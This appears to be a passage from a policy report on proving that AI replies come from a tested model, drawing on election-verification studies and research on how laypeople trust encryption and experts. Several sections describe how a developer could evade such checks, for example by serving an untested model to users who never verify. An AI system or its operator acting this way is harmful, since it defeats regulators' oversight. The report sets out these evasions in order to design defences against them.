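Some of the Rice researchers then worked on STAR-Vote with computer scientists and the elections office of Travis County, Texas. They applied lessons from the earlier systems and tested prototypes as they went. Quesenbery and Baumeister (2026), in *Innovation for accessible and secure voting*, report that this reduced the burden on voters and improved success rates in testing. That suggests much of the trouble in 2014 came from poor design, and that voters can use an encrypted system if they hardly have to deal with the encryption. The evidence comes from a prototype, though. The county sought bids to build STAR-Vote, but no company offered an acceptable price.

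ElectionGuard, a later project that took over much of STAR-Vote's technology, puts the encryption inside a commercial ballot scanner. Voters mark and scan their ballots as usual, then get a confirmation code. A voter who throws the code away has still voted, which removes the worst failure in the Rice experiment. Designers of an AI service could likewise ensure that a user who ignores the proof still gets her answer.

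Good design also seems to get more people to check, at least among volunteers. VoteHub, a mobile app for absentee voting, offers an optional ballot check. In mock elections in 2023, 40 per cent of 50 high-school students completed it, as did 45 per cent of 22 young adults and 62 per cent of the blind and low-vision participants. Quesenbery and Baumeister consider these rates higher than security probably requires. However, people who sign up to test a voting app are probably more curious about its features than the average voter.

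### Ability and habit

A low detection rate can mean that people cannot spot errors or that they do not look. Experiments with ballot-marking machines distinguish these explanations, because voters only have to read a printout and see whether it lists the right names.

People who are told to check a printed ballot can find nearly all the errors on it. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) had 64 people vote from a printed list and then told them to mark any errors on the printed ballot. The ballots had either 5 or 40 contests, and the researchers had altered between one and ten of them. Over 1,440 contests, the participants missed three alterations and flagged one correct entry. Most of those contests were unaltered, so the overall error rate makes the task look easier than it was. If the groups were of equal size, there were 224 alterations,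 and the participants caught 221, or nearly 99 per cent. They needed about a minute for a short ballot and almost four for a long one.

Without prompting, hardly anyone looks. In an earlier experiment, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, had 108 people vote on a similar machine that altered either one contest or 40 per cent of them. Half the participants got reminders on the screen and in person. In that group 44 per cent examined the printout, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Of the 25 people who looked, 19 noticed something wrong. The overall detection rate was therefore

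0.23 × 0.76 ≈ 0.18,

and the first factor accounts for most of the failure.

The most realistic experiment took place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues bought real voting machines on eBay, modified them to print ballots, and invited library visitors to try "a new type of voting machine". The ballot came from the city's latest midterm election, and on every printout the machine changed the participant's choice in one of 13 races. The 241 participants did not know that the study was about security. An observer noted who looked at the paper for at least two seconds and who complained.

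| What participants got | Number | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder on arrival | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates and the official-record reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
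| A list of candidates and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. Speaking to voters helped if they already had the paper in their hands. The last row is encouraging, but it describes 21 people who were voting from a list of candidates that someone else had chosen, and few voters bring a list to a real election.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that motivation is the only problem. Of the 36 unprompted people in Ann Arbor who looked at their printout, about one in five noticed the change, compared with three-quarters in Houston. Everyone in Houston had a list to compare with the paper, and some had many altered contests to find. In Ann Arbor, a two-second glance counted as looking, and people had to remember how they had voted in 13 races. Remembering votes in a dozen minor races is much less reliable than comparing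 two documents, which people can do almost perfectly.

Interviews help explain why so few people look. The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* describes 35 people who each voted once by hand and once on a machine. Most assumed that the printer would reproduce their choices, as a home printer does. Fewer than half realised that the paper was the vote that officials would count, and some took it for a receipt. The machines' instructions to check the screen before printing also made that check seem like the last step. Surprisingly, participants with less education or greater accessibility needs were more likely to verify their ballots.

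An AI user who gets a proof with a reply is in a similar position. She has no reason to suspect the service, and the proof looks like a receipt. Unlike the voter, though, she can have a program do the comparison. Acemyan and colleagues recommend security that requires no effort from the user, and give the example of banks, which encrypt online transactions without involving the customer. An app that checked every proof automatically would largely remove the problem of habit, but users would then depend on whoever wrote the app.

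### How many real voters verify in Estonia

Laboratory rates may be too low, since nothing is at stake in a mock election, or too high, since people know that someone is watching. Estonia has figures from real elections, where people who vote online can use an app to confirm that their vote reached the server. RIA, the state authority that manages the election computers, reports in *I-voting* that nearly 10 per cent of online voters did so in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest share until then.

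Valimised.ee, the official election site, lists 270,818 online votes out of 594,117 for the October 2025 local elections, but its participation figures do not show how many voters verified their votes. If the share of online voters who check stayed at 10 per cent, about 27,000 people did so. The next national figure should come from the 2027 parliamentary election. Voters will not be able to vote by phone in that election because the Supreme Court overturned a decision to allow it, according to ERR's *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting in 2027* (2026).

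Whether ten per cent is enough depends on how many votes a cheat would need to alter, though the figure may sound low for a country with two decades of online voting.

### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose a cheat alters m records that belong to m different people. Each of those people, independently of the others, has probability c of checking the record, noticing the fault and reporting it. A single altered record escapes with probability 1 − c, so all of them escape with probability

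(1 − c)^m.

If c is 1 per cent, a cheat who alters 100 records escapes detection with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. With 500 altered records, the probability falls to 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007.

If c is small, the chance of escape falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3/c. That is 300 records if c is 1 per cent, and about 45 if c is 6.6 per cent, the share who complained without prompting in Ann Arbor. In Estonia, m would be about 30 if everyone who verifies would also notice and report a fault.

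The chance of detecting fraud depends on how many votes are altered and what share of voters check, not on the size of the electorate. Changing the result of a national election usually means altering thousands of votes, so at least one voter would almost certainly report a problem even if very few checked. In a village where ten altered votes decide the result, the fraud would have a 90 per cent chance of going undetected if 1 per cent of voters checked.

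The formula also helps with the large amount of computing that proofs for AI require. Suppose the developer must commit to each reply when sending it, and a random draw then selects one reply in 10,000 for proof. Even if a proof takes 95 times the chip time of the reply, total chip time rises by less than 1 per cent. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 30,000 replies, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that the draw missed them all, and a popular service sends that many replies within minutes.

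Sampling therefore works well against a developer that cheats to save money. It hardly protects someone who gets a single false reply, because the chance of catching that reply is one in 10,000. Missing a single case is somewhat tolerable in an election, since one altered vote rarely changes the winner. It may not be tolerable under a safety rule about biological weapons, because a few answers from an untested model could cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

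### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the cheat cannot tell who will check. Suppose one person in ten always checks and the others never do. A cheat who picks 50 victims at random escapes with probability 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, but one who can recognise the checkers can avoid them and always escape. Voting machines may be able to identify likely checkers. In Ann Arbor, 74 per cent of the people who noticed the alteration had voted in every race, compared with 63 per cent of those who did not notice. The difference was not statistically significant, but Bernhard and colleagues point out that malicious software could use such a pattern, because it can detect which races a voter skips.

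An AI developer would know much more, including which accounts had asked for proofs before. It could serve the tested model to those accounts and a cheaper one to everybody else. A random draw made after the reply prevents this, as long as the developer cannot influence it. A regulator could also send its own requests from accounts that look ordinary. Wallach wants auditors to test voting machines on election day, and election researchers have proposed a similar disguise for them. Kortum and colleagues describe each auditor following a randomly generated profile of a typical local voter, including how long to spend on each race and which ones to skip.

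The formula also treats every record as a separate chance of detection. If 500 false replies go to ten users who each check everything or nothing, there are only ten such chances. If 1 per cent of users check, the cheat escapes with probability 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90.

A voter's report of a misprint also achieves nothing if nobody believes it. Bernhard and colleagues consider a race with a margin of 1 per cent and polling places of 1,000 voters each. To reverse the result, a cheat needs five altered votes per polling place to go uncorrected, since each one shifts the margin by two. If voters catch and correct 20 per cent of the misprints, the machines must alter 5/0.8 = 6.25 ballots per polling place, which produces 1.25 complaints. If voters catch 80 per cent, the machines must alter 25 ballots, which produces 20 complaints and might prompt an investigation.

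At the unprompted rate of 6.6 per cent, the same calculation gives about 0.35 complaints per polling place, or roughly 350 across 1,000 polling places. Under the formula, the chance of escaping detection is then practically zero. Yet most poll workers would hear no complaint all day, and the rest would usually hear one, from a voter who might have pressed the wrong name. Some voters would also blame themselves. Of the 44 people in Ann Arbor who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey, five thought they might have caused it. The complaints become alarming only when someone adds them up, so Bernhard and colleagues recommend that officials track the rate of reported errors.

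Waiting for several reports before acting can undo most of the protection. With c at 1 per cent and 500 altered records, officials can expect five reports. If they wait for ten instead of investigating the first, the cheat's chance of escape rises from under 1 per cent to about 97 per cent.

Officials set such thresholds because even honest systems produce complaints. In the Rice experiment, eight of the nine people who tried to copy all their Scantegrity codes made at least one mistake. Each of them could later have found a mismatch and wrongly concluded that someone had tampered with their ballot. If 1,000 voters in a city tried to copy all their codes and made mistakes at the same rate, nearly 900 of them could raise a false alarm, and five genuine reports would be very hard to find among them. Prompting more people to check would increase both false and genuine reports. Prêt à Voter avoids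 copying errors by printing the receipt for the voter.

Proofs about AI replies have an advantage here, because a program does the comparison and anyone can run it again. A user whose check fails can send the file to the regulator, which can repeat the check instead of relying on her word. But she could have damaged or altered the file, so the developer should have to sign every reply and proof it sends. A signed proof that fails would then be evidence against the developer, and a single report could justify an investigation. The developer could still send no proof and blame a technical fault, so the regulator would also have to count missing proofs as failures.

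## Explaining cryptographic guarantees to people who cannot read them

An app can check a proof for a user who knows no cryptography, but someone still has to tell her what the result means. If she misreads it, she may dismiss good evidence or rely on a guarantee that the proof doesn't provide. Most research on this problem concerns encryption, which about a billion people started using when WhatsApp turned it on for their messages, whether or not they understood it.

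### What people think encryption does

In *When is a Tree Really a Truck?*, Wu and Zappala (2018) interviewed 19 Americans by phone and asked them to draw what happens when they encrypt a sentence and a picture. Some thought of encryption as a barrier that keeps unwanted people out and leaves the data unchanged. Others thought that it alters the data in some unknown way, replaces it using a cipher, or scrambles it several times. In all these views, encryption locks something up so that only certain people can get in. That idea is good enough for understanding a locked phone, but it helps little with a signature or a proof, which is meant to convince someone that a statement is true.

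The participants also disagreed sharply about how strong encryption is, and many thought that likely attackers could break it. Their confidence in encryption did not appear to depend on how accurate or detailed their ideas about it were. Nineteen interviews are too few to rule out a connection, but they gave no evidence that people who trust encryption understand it better.

An earlier study, *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, 2017), interviewed 60 people in Britain, most for about 90 minutes. It asked about end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that carries a message from reading it. Only three participants could distinguish it from encryption that protects a message on its way to the company's server, and two of those three called themselves security experts. All but two participants thought no secure messaging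 tool could protect them from a technically skilled attacker. Most also considered ordinary text messages safer than internet messaging, often because the government regulates phone companies or because banks send sensitive details by text.

The same people could be far too trusting about other risks. Fifty of the 60 did not think anyone could alter a message on its way to the recipient, although they doubted it could stay secret. Fifty-seven explained digital signatures incorrectly, for example as scanned handwritten signatures, and one thought the term meant a font in Microsoft Word. A notice that "the laboratory has digitally signed this result" would have meant little to them. They also saw published code and security audits as weaknesses, because they assumed security depends on hiding how a system works. A regulator should still publish its code, since specialists need it to find faults,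 but it should explain that reason to the public.

Two-thirds of these participants were students, so the numbers are a poor guide to the whole population. There seems to be no direct replication of either study. The closest is *In Encryption We Don't Trust*, which compares interviews from before and after WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption and told its users about it. Even afterwards, people did not trust the encryption they were using. *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026), an EU-wide survey by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), found that people value encryption highly but still worry about outsiders reading their messages. The survey measured attitudes, and people can value encryption while misunderstanding it.

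### A receipt that seemed to give away the vote

Voters in the Australian state of Victoria used an end-to-end verifiable system called vVote in the 2014 state election. It was a version of Prêt à Voter in which each voter entered her preferences on a tablet. Her receipt listed her preference numbers in the shuffled order of her candidate list, but without the names. Once she had compared the receipt with the list and destroyed the list, the receipt no longer showed whom she had voted for.

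*Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (Burton, Culnane and Schneider, 2018) reports that more than half of surveyed voters wrongly thought the receipt revealed their vote. The survey took place in London, where voters from Victoria, Australia, cast 973 of the 1,121 electronic votes. Only about a quarter of the respondents who were worried about electronic voting made this mistake. Perhaps worried voters paid closer attention, or people who already understood such systems were more likely to worry. The paper does not give the number of respondents, so it is hard to judge how reliable this difference is.

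The mistake matters because a secret ballot protects people from threats only if they believe it is secret. Suppose a man tells his wife how to vote and demands to see her receipt. If she thinks the receipt shows how she voted, she may obey him, even though the cryptography works and he could learn nothing from it. If he believes it too, he has more reason to threaten her.

Election staff heard little about this confusion. Before the election, officials had feared that voters would see the shuffled numbers and think the system had changed their votes. Staff reported only a handful of such cases and resolved them all. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that people understand a system. The staff may not have understood it either, since three-quarters of those surveyed said they did but gave inconsistent answers about how voters could look up receipts or audit a candidate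 list.

The difficulty of explaining vVote also weakened its security. Voters had the right to have one candidate list audited and then vote with another. An audit would have exposed a machine that printed the names in the wrong order. Officials did not tell voters about this right because they thought it was too complicated to understand at a polling place. An AI regulator could easily make the same choice about a confusing check, which would then protect nobody.

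### Which mistakes matter

People can underestimate a guarantee, like the voters who thought their receipts exposed them, or overestimate it. They can also be right for the wrong reason. Most of the London voters trusted vVote, but their trust was closely related to whether they had found it pleasant to use and had little to do with whether they understood the verification. If vVote counted their votes correctly, they were right to trust it, but they would probably have trusted a rigged system just as much if its touchscreen had been as pleasant to use.

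It is easy to make people believe too much. In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,457 people in Britain to imagine selling their driving data through an online marketplace. A third read that the marketplace would see all the data and give buyers only statistics. Another third read about multi-party computation, a real technique that lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The rest read a similar description of "Data Computation Protection", which the researchers had made up.

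| Average score from 1 to 5 | Marketplace sees the data | Real technique | Invented technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 2.99 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Trust in the buyers | 2.96 | 3.16 | 3.12 |
| Willingness to share | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.02 |

The invented technique did about as well as the real one, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. This is understandable, because both descriptions promised much the same protection and a layperson has no way to tell which promise is true. A developer could therefore probably reassure the public as well by describing a proof system as by building one, so public confidence is not evidence that the system works.

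To give informed consent, a person needs to understand the consequences more than the mechanism. A patient can agree to take aspirin without knowing how it works, as long as she knows what it might do to her. Likewise, someone who imagines a zero-knowledge proof as a kind of password can still make an informed choice to use an AI service if she is right about what the proof protects her from. Someone who thinks the proof guarantees harmless answers cannot, because she is accepting a risk she does not know about. Someone who thinks the proof is worthless but uses the service anyway still gives valid consent, because she has accepted more risk than she faces. If she avoids the service for that reason, she misses out on a useful service because of a misunderstanding.

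For safety, believing too much is again the worst mistake, but the beliefs of voters and officials may matter most, because the victims of a biological weapon may never have used the service or seen one of its proofs. If the public takes "the proof passed" to mean "the model is safe", there will be little pressure to replace a test that a patient attacker can get around. Disbelief does less harm here than in voting, because the app can reject a false proof whatever the user thinks of it. Being right for the wrong reason causes no trouble until something changes. After news of a flaw like the ones in Zcash, a user who trusts the service because its app is well designed will not realize that the flaw has removed the grounds for trusting it.

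### Which explanations work

No published experiment seems to have tested how laypeople understand zero-knowledge proofs. The best evidence on attestation comes from McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), who studied explanations of trusted execution environments in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*. These environments are protected areas of a processor, and attestation reports on the software inside them. The researchers collected 36 existing explanations, most of them technical, and wrote 12 short ones. In the first of two surveys, 469 American crowdworkers each read one of the 12, imagined giving personal data to a medical study and to the maker of a smart-home device, and then answered true-or-false questions.

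Naming a danger helped most. Some explanations added that the hardware protects data even if other software on the computer is malicious. In three of the four versions of the scenarios, this roughly tripled the odds that people would answer a question about malicious software correctly. If 70 per cent would have known the answer anyway, the odds rise from 7:3 to 21:3, and the share who know it rises to

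21 / (21 + 3) = 87.5 per cent.

Plain language also helped people understand who could see the data, although the effect was statistically significant in only one version.

People were much worse at working out what they had not read. While 87.2 per cent knew that the research or development team could access their data, only 57.2 per cent concluded that someone on the team could steal it. In general, participants answered 86.5 per cent of questions about the technology's features correctly, but 71.5 per cent of those about its limits. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gets half of such questions right. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, people really knew the answer only

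2 × 0.715 − 1 = 43 per cent

of the time, compared with 73 per cent for features. McCall and colleagues point out that the questions about limits also required more inference, so the gap may not come from the subject alone. One limit that people missed was that the hardware does not guarantee a correct result. AI users could easily make the same mistake and take an attested answer for a true one.

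In the second survey, two-thirds of the 497 new participants could also read answers to common questions, including how attestation works. They did better than the other participants on the facts these answers covered, but worse on the limits in 32 of 40 comparisons. Only two of those differences were statistically significant, so the harm may be small, but there is no sign of a benefit. Information did increase confidence. Of those given some explanation, 80.3 per cent said the protected hardware made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52.3 per cent of those given none. Their willingness to use the technology hardly changed, partly because they had other worries, such as who was on the team and whether someone would sell their data.

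A few participants disliked the word "trusted" in the technology's name, and one said it made them less confident. Others became suspicious when they read that researchers were still looking for better ways to verify the software. A regulator should keep accurate statements like this one, even if they reduce confidence in it somewhat.

Schaewitz, Lakotta and colleagues write in *Peeking Into the Black Box* (2021) that attempts to explain cryptography to non-specialists have had limited success, partly because they tried to convey detailed expert knowledge. They write that metaphors can communicate benefits and limits more compactly. Differential privacy is hard to explain because it limits a risk without removing it. It adds random noise to published statistics so that including any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can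 rise by at most about 10.5 per cent of its original value. McCall and colleagues report that earlier research on explaining differential privacy found metaphors helpful but also misleading, while more direct explanations improved understanding but left people struggling with the jargon.

There is little evidence that demonstrations work. *Make the Voodoo Box Go Bleep Bloop* (2025), a paper on how people understand microchips, describes an earlier comparison of six ways to display security in a messaging app. A simple line of text was enough, and users' existing expectations mattered more than the display. In London, about half the respondents had compared the two vVote sheets, but either many of them still misunderstood the receipt or nearly everyone who skipped the comparison did.

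The story of Peggy's two balls is both a metaphor and a demonstration, and it explains well how someone can prove a fact without revealing a secret. It would probably not help a user of an AI service much, because the user's most likely mistake is to misunderstand which fact the proof establishes, and Victor, in the story, already knows exactly which fact is in dispute.

### A two-sentence statement for the running example

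Suppose a developer can prove that every word of a reply came from the tested model. Its marketing department might write: "Every answer carries a zero-knowledge proof, so you can trust that our AI meets the government's safety standard." This uses a term that few readers know, asks for trust, and invites them to conclude that the answers are safe. A regulator could require this instead:

> This check shows that your answer came from the AI model that passed the government's safety test in March, and not from a cheaper or untested one. It does not show that the answer is correct or harmless, or that the test was strict enough. The check would still pass if the company had switched off the model's safety filter.

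The first sentence gives the result in ordinary words and names the danger the proof rules out. The second spells out the limits, because people who read only that the proof "covers the weights" are unlikely to work out that the filter could be off. The statement leaves out the hash function, the circuit and the laboratory's signature because users do not need them to decide whether to rely on an answer. A link can give specialists the details.

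The wording shown to users has to match what the proof covers. If the developer proves one reply in 10,000, most users will get no proof, and they should be told that the company must prove a random sample of its answers. If the proof covers only a single token, as FlashProve's does by default, the wording "your answer came from" is false.

The statement is also only a guess about what people will understand, so the regulator should test it before requiring it. It could show the statement to 500 ordinary users and a plain green tick to 500 others, then ask both groups whether a passed check means the answer is safe and whether the filter could be off. With groups this size, each percentage would be accurate to within about 4 points. If most readers of the statement still thought the check guaranteed a safe answer, the regulator would have to rewrite it, even if every word was accurate. The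 developer should not have the final say on the wording, since it gains customers when people overestimate what the check proves.

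## Choosing independent verifiers and judging when to believe them

A user may read a clear notice that her answer came from the tested model, but she still has to believe whoever wrote the checking program and whoever inspected the circuit. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, because she holds a belief on the word of others whose reasons she cannot assess. A regulator can make her reliance more reasonable by appointing independent verifiers to run the checks, people or organisations that the developer does not choose, pay or equip, but she then has to decide whether to believe them.

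### Reasons for taking someone's word

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that someone can have good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that another person has good reasons for it. He also argued that it is often bad advice to tell people to examine the evidence for themselves, though many consider this what a rational person should do. A patient who overrules her cancer specialist after an evening of reading, for example, probably has less accurate beliefs than before. Hardwig still considered a layperson's reliance on an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's evidence.

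Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that she lacks the expert's reasons but denies that she must be blind. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. In the same way, a novice choosing between two experts may have five kinds of evidence about them:

1. the arguments they give, and how they cope with each other's objections
2. agreement from other experts
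3. assessments by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and professional licences
4. signs of bias or a financial interest
5. their record of being right

A novice can rarely judge the arguments directly, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater knowledge, though a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. He considers track records more promising. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can recognise her expertise without acquiring it.

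Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic about laypeople in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Using climate change as her example, she argued that an ordinary citizen with internet access can find out whether scientists work in the relevant field, have been dishonest, or keep repeating refuted claims, and whether the field agrees. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether a novice can reliably reach a better-justified judgment when experts disagree. Both views may be right about different cases. Climate science has decades of published work and a large majority on one side, whereas the public may have to rely on a few people who have only recently studied a new proof system to judge it.

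The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people need to place trust in those who deserve it, and that publishing more information does little for people who cannot assess it. For most users, a short public record of who checked the circuit code, who paid the checkers and what they got wrong last time might help where ten thousand pages of the code would not.

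### Whether dependence means rule by experts

If citizens have to believe the verifiers, the verifiers may seem to govern them. A body that decides whether a model complies with the law also decides, in practice, which models people may use, and nobody elected it. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* describes expert advice as necessary for legitimate decisions, but expertise alone is not sufficient. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that knowing what should happen does not by itself give a person the authority to decide it.

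A common reply, developed by the political theorist Thomas Christiano, is that citizens choose the aims and experts work out the means. For example, the legislature decides that developers may serve only tested models, and the verifiers only report whether they did. That works for questions such as whether a proof passes, but some technical questions include political ones. Solberg found that when a model is converted so that a developer can prove its output, some of its top-ranked tokens change. Whether the law should treat the converted version as "the tested model" depends on how much risk the public will accept, and a cryptographer has no special authority on that.

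Citizens can replace the experts, at least through the officials who appoint them, but only if they hear about failures, and a faulty proof system may show no visible signs of failing. Competing verifiers help because each has a reason to expose the others' mistakes, which gives voters and journalists something to act on.

Another problem with the objection is that, without verifiers, citizens would have to depend on the developer, which knows even more than verifiers do and has a stronger motive to mislead the public. Citizens can limit the harm from relying on verifiers by restricting them to reporting findings and leaving the definitions, the penalties and the decision to stop a service to officials whom voters can remove.

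### What a non-expert could check about the lattice results

A recent scare about encryption shows how Goldman's tests work in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is supposed to withstand quantum computers. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three support the security of such systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on the kind of problem behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-DSA is a signature scheme, so a testing laboratory might well use it to sign a model's safety certificate. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older and widely used system.

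The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation against the US standards than the best attacks already known, which were themselves far from feasible. On 3 December, NIST (2026), which issues the standards, announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards.

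Assurances that no practical attack on ML-DSA exists are harder to check than an announcement that a scheme is broken, because no demonstration can show that an attack doesn't exist. After Anthropic's attack on the signature scheme HAWK in July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that users could generate fresh HAWK-256 keys and test the attack on them. A sceptic with a computer could therefore watch it succeed without understanding lattices.

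**The arguments.** The panel explained itself in about a page, and a patient layperson could follow the outline. Very roughly, the attack takes n^(c × log n) steps, where n is the size of each component of the lattice and c depends on how many components there are. Both standards keep n at 256. Since 256 is 2^8, the number of steps is

256^(8c) = 2^(64c).

If c were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. The panel put the cost far above 2^1000 for even the smallest versions, which means that c is at least 16 on this simplified formula. The reassurance therefore depends on the value of c, which the headline result, "quasi-polynomial time", does not specify. Lean checked the proofs in Anthropic's papers, but the panel estimated the cost of attacking the real standards separately, with the help of AI models. A non-expert could see that 2^1000 steps are impossible, since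 the number is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but she could not check whether 2^1000 was a fair lower limit.

Specialists outside the panel agreed within days. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, saw no immediate threat but warned against dismissing the result. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated the advice to move to post-quantum systems. The agency's statement counts for less, because it can endorse the advice without examining the attack.

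**Credentials** were the easiest thing to check. The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members by name, with links to their pages at universities such as Stanford and MIT and at a few companies. An hour of searching would show that several helped create modern lattice cryptography.

**Interests.** The same search would also show that some of the 21 panel members have an interest in defending the standards, which is a reason for caution. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both standards, and other members have built careers on lattices. NIST chose the standards and would be embarrassed if they failed. The panel states on its website that members serve in a personal capacity, but does not say who funds it, if anyone does. However, the panel also made two points that people who only wanted to protect lattices would be unlikely to volunteer. It wrote that it was reasonable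 to expect better attacks soon, and it urged NIST to standardise systems based on different mathematics, even less efficient ones.

The panel had no track record. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November, one day before its first statement. NIST has a long record, but a novice would find it hard to interpret. In May 2026 the agency advanced HAWK in its competition while warning that the scheme's assumptions needed more study. Two months later Anthropic's attack weakened HAWK, and its designers withdrew it, although the larger versions were still impractical to break. A novice could read this as a mistake by NIST or as a good warning. A successful attack on the standards would publicly prove NIST wrong, but there is no future date on which they will be proved sound, as there is for an eclipse prediction.

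On balance, a non-expert had good reason in early December to believe that the published attack was impractical. Well-qualified people had signed a specific claim, any rival could have become famous by refuting it, and others outside the group agreed. She had much less reason to believe that the standards would last for decades, and the panel did not claim that they would.

She could easily have misjudged what the assurances covered. At about the same time, the US National Security Agency had warned people to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), this warning resulted from other findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that remain unpublished. The panel's statement was about the lattice papers, so it gave no assurance about those findings. Most of Goldman's tests can't be applied to secret findings, which leaves a layperson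 to judge only the reputation and interests of the agency that issues the warning.

### Catching a false proof and being believed

A regulator choosing verifiers has to ask whether they would catch a false proof and whether the public would believe them. Catching false proofs and earning public trust require different qualities.

To catch a proof that fails the check, one competent and honest verifier can be enough. The detection formula depends on the share of records that somebody checks, and a single organisation with enough computers can check every proof that it receives. Appointing several verifiers guards against the chance that any one of them is corrupt or incompetent. If each of five has an independent one-in-five chance of being so, all five fail with probability

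0.2^5 = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000.

The one good verifier must be able to make its finding count. If four verifiers accept a proof and a fifth rejects it, the regulator should rerun the check on the disputed file. Anyone who runs a correct program on the same data gets the same result, and if the programs disagree, programmers can find the exact step where they diverge. Deciding by majority vote would remove the protection of having several verifiers, because faulty ones could outvote the good one. Verifiers must also have access to the proofs. Election authorities publish their evidence, but a proof about an AI reply involves the user's question and the answer, which may be private. Verifiers will probably see only replies that users send them or that are selected at random.

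Verifiers need more than competence to be believed, because people who distrust each other also distrust each other's experts. Suppose a consumer group suspects the AI industry and the developers suspect the regulator. If the regulator picks five professors, they may find every false proof and still convince neither side. Each side is more likely to accept the result if a verifier it chose reaches the same conclusion. The choice of verifier can also matter between countries. No member of the lattice panel lists an affiliation in China, so an official in Beijing might reasonably want a second opinion on an American standard. A verifier might raise false alarms to please the side that chose it, but other verifiers could expose them by rerunning the check.

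Who pays a verifier also matters. Goldman cites a comparison of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of their better drugs. Still, a citizen who knows nothing about oncology can use these figures. A regulator could charge all developers a fee and pay verifiers from the pool, regardless of their findings. Verifiers also need their own computers and programs, so that a developer cannot influence a check through equipment it supplies.

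Verifiers must also be free to publish, an issue that already arises for outside assessors at AI companies. If a developer can veto bad news, the public can't infer anything from a verifier's silence. The lattice panel could have made its position clearer. Anthropic shared its results with several members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The panel disclosed this in its statement but did not say what conditions came with the early access. The members probably just made an ordinary agreement to wait for publication, but one more sentence stating the conditions would have removed the doubt.

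The public also needs to know beforehand what happens when a verifier reports a failure. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the lattice panel accidentally strengthened the rumours it hoped to calm. Its new website listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement, and people took the panel's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. If the same group had been publishing routine assessments for years, a new one would have alarmed far fewer people.

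An AI regulator should appoint its verifiers before anything goes wrong and have them report on fixed dates, even when they have nothing to report. Its published rules could require at least two other verifiers to rerun any failed check within a day, specify who may suspend the service in the meantime, and set a deadline for a public explanation. Users would then see that a failed check had started a known procedure, and journalists would know when to expect an answer.

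### Ten verifiers with one program

Ten organisations accepting a proof may be no stronger evidence than one, if the other nine simply follow the first. Goldman makes the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is right exactly as often as the guru and so looks just as reliable, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by polling them.

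Bayes' theorem makes the point precisely. Let H be the claim that a proof is genuine. Evidence for H multiplies the odds of H by the probability of that evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. If verifier X has already accepted the proof, acceptance by verifier Y multiplies the odds again by

P(Y accepts | X accepts, H true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, H false).

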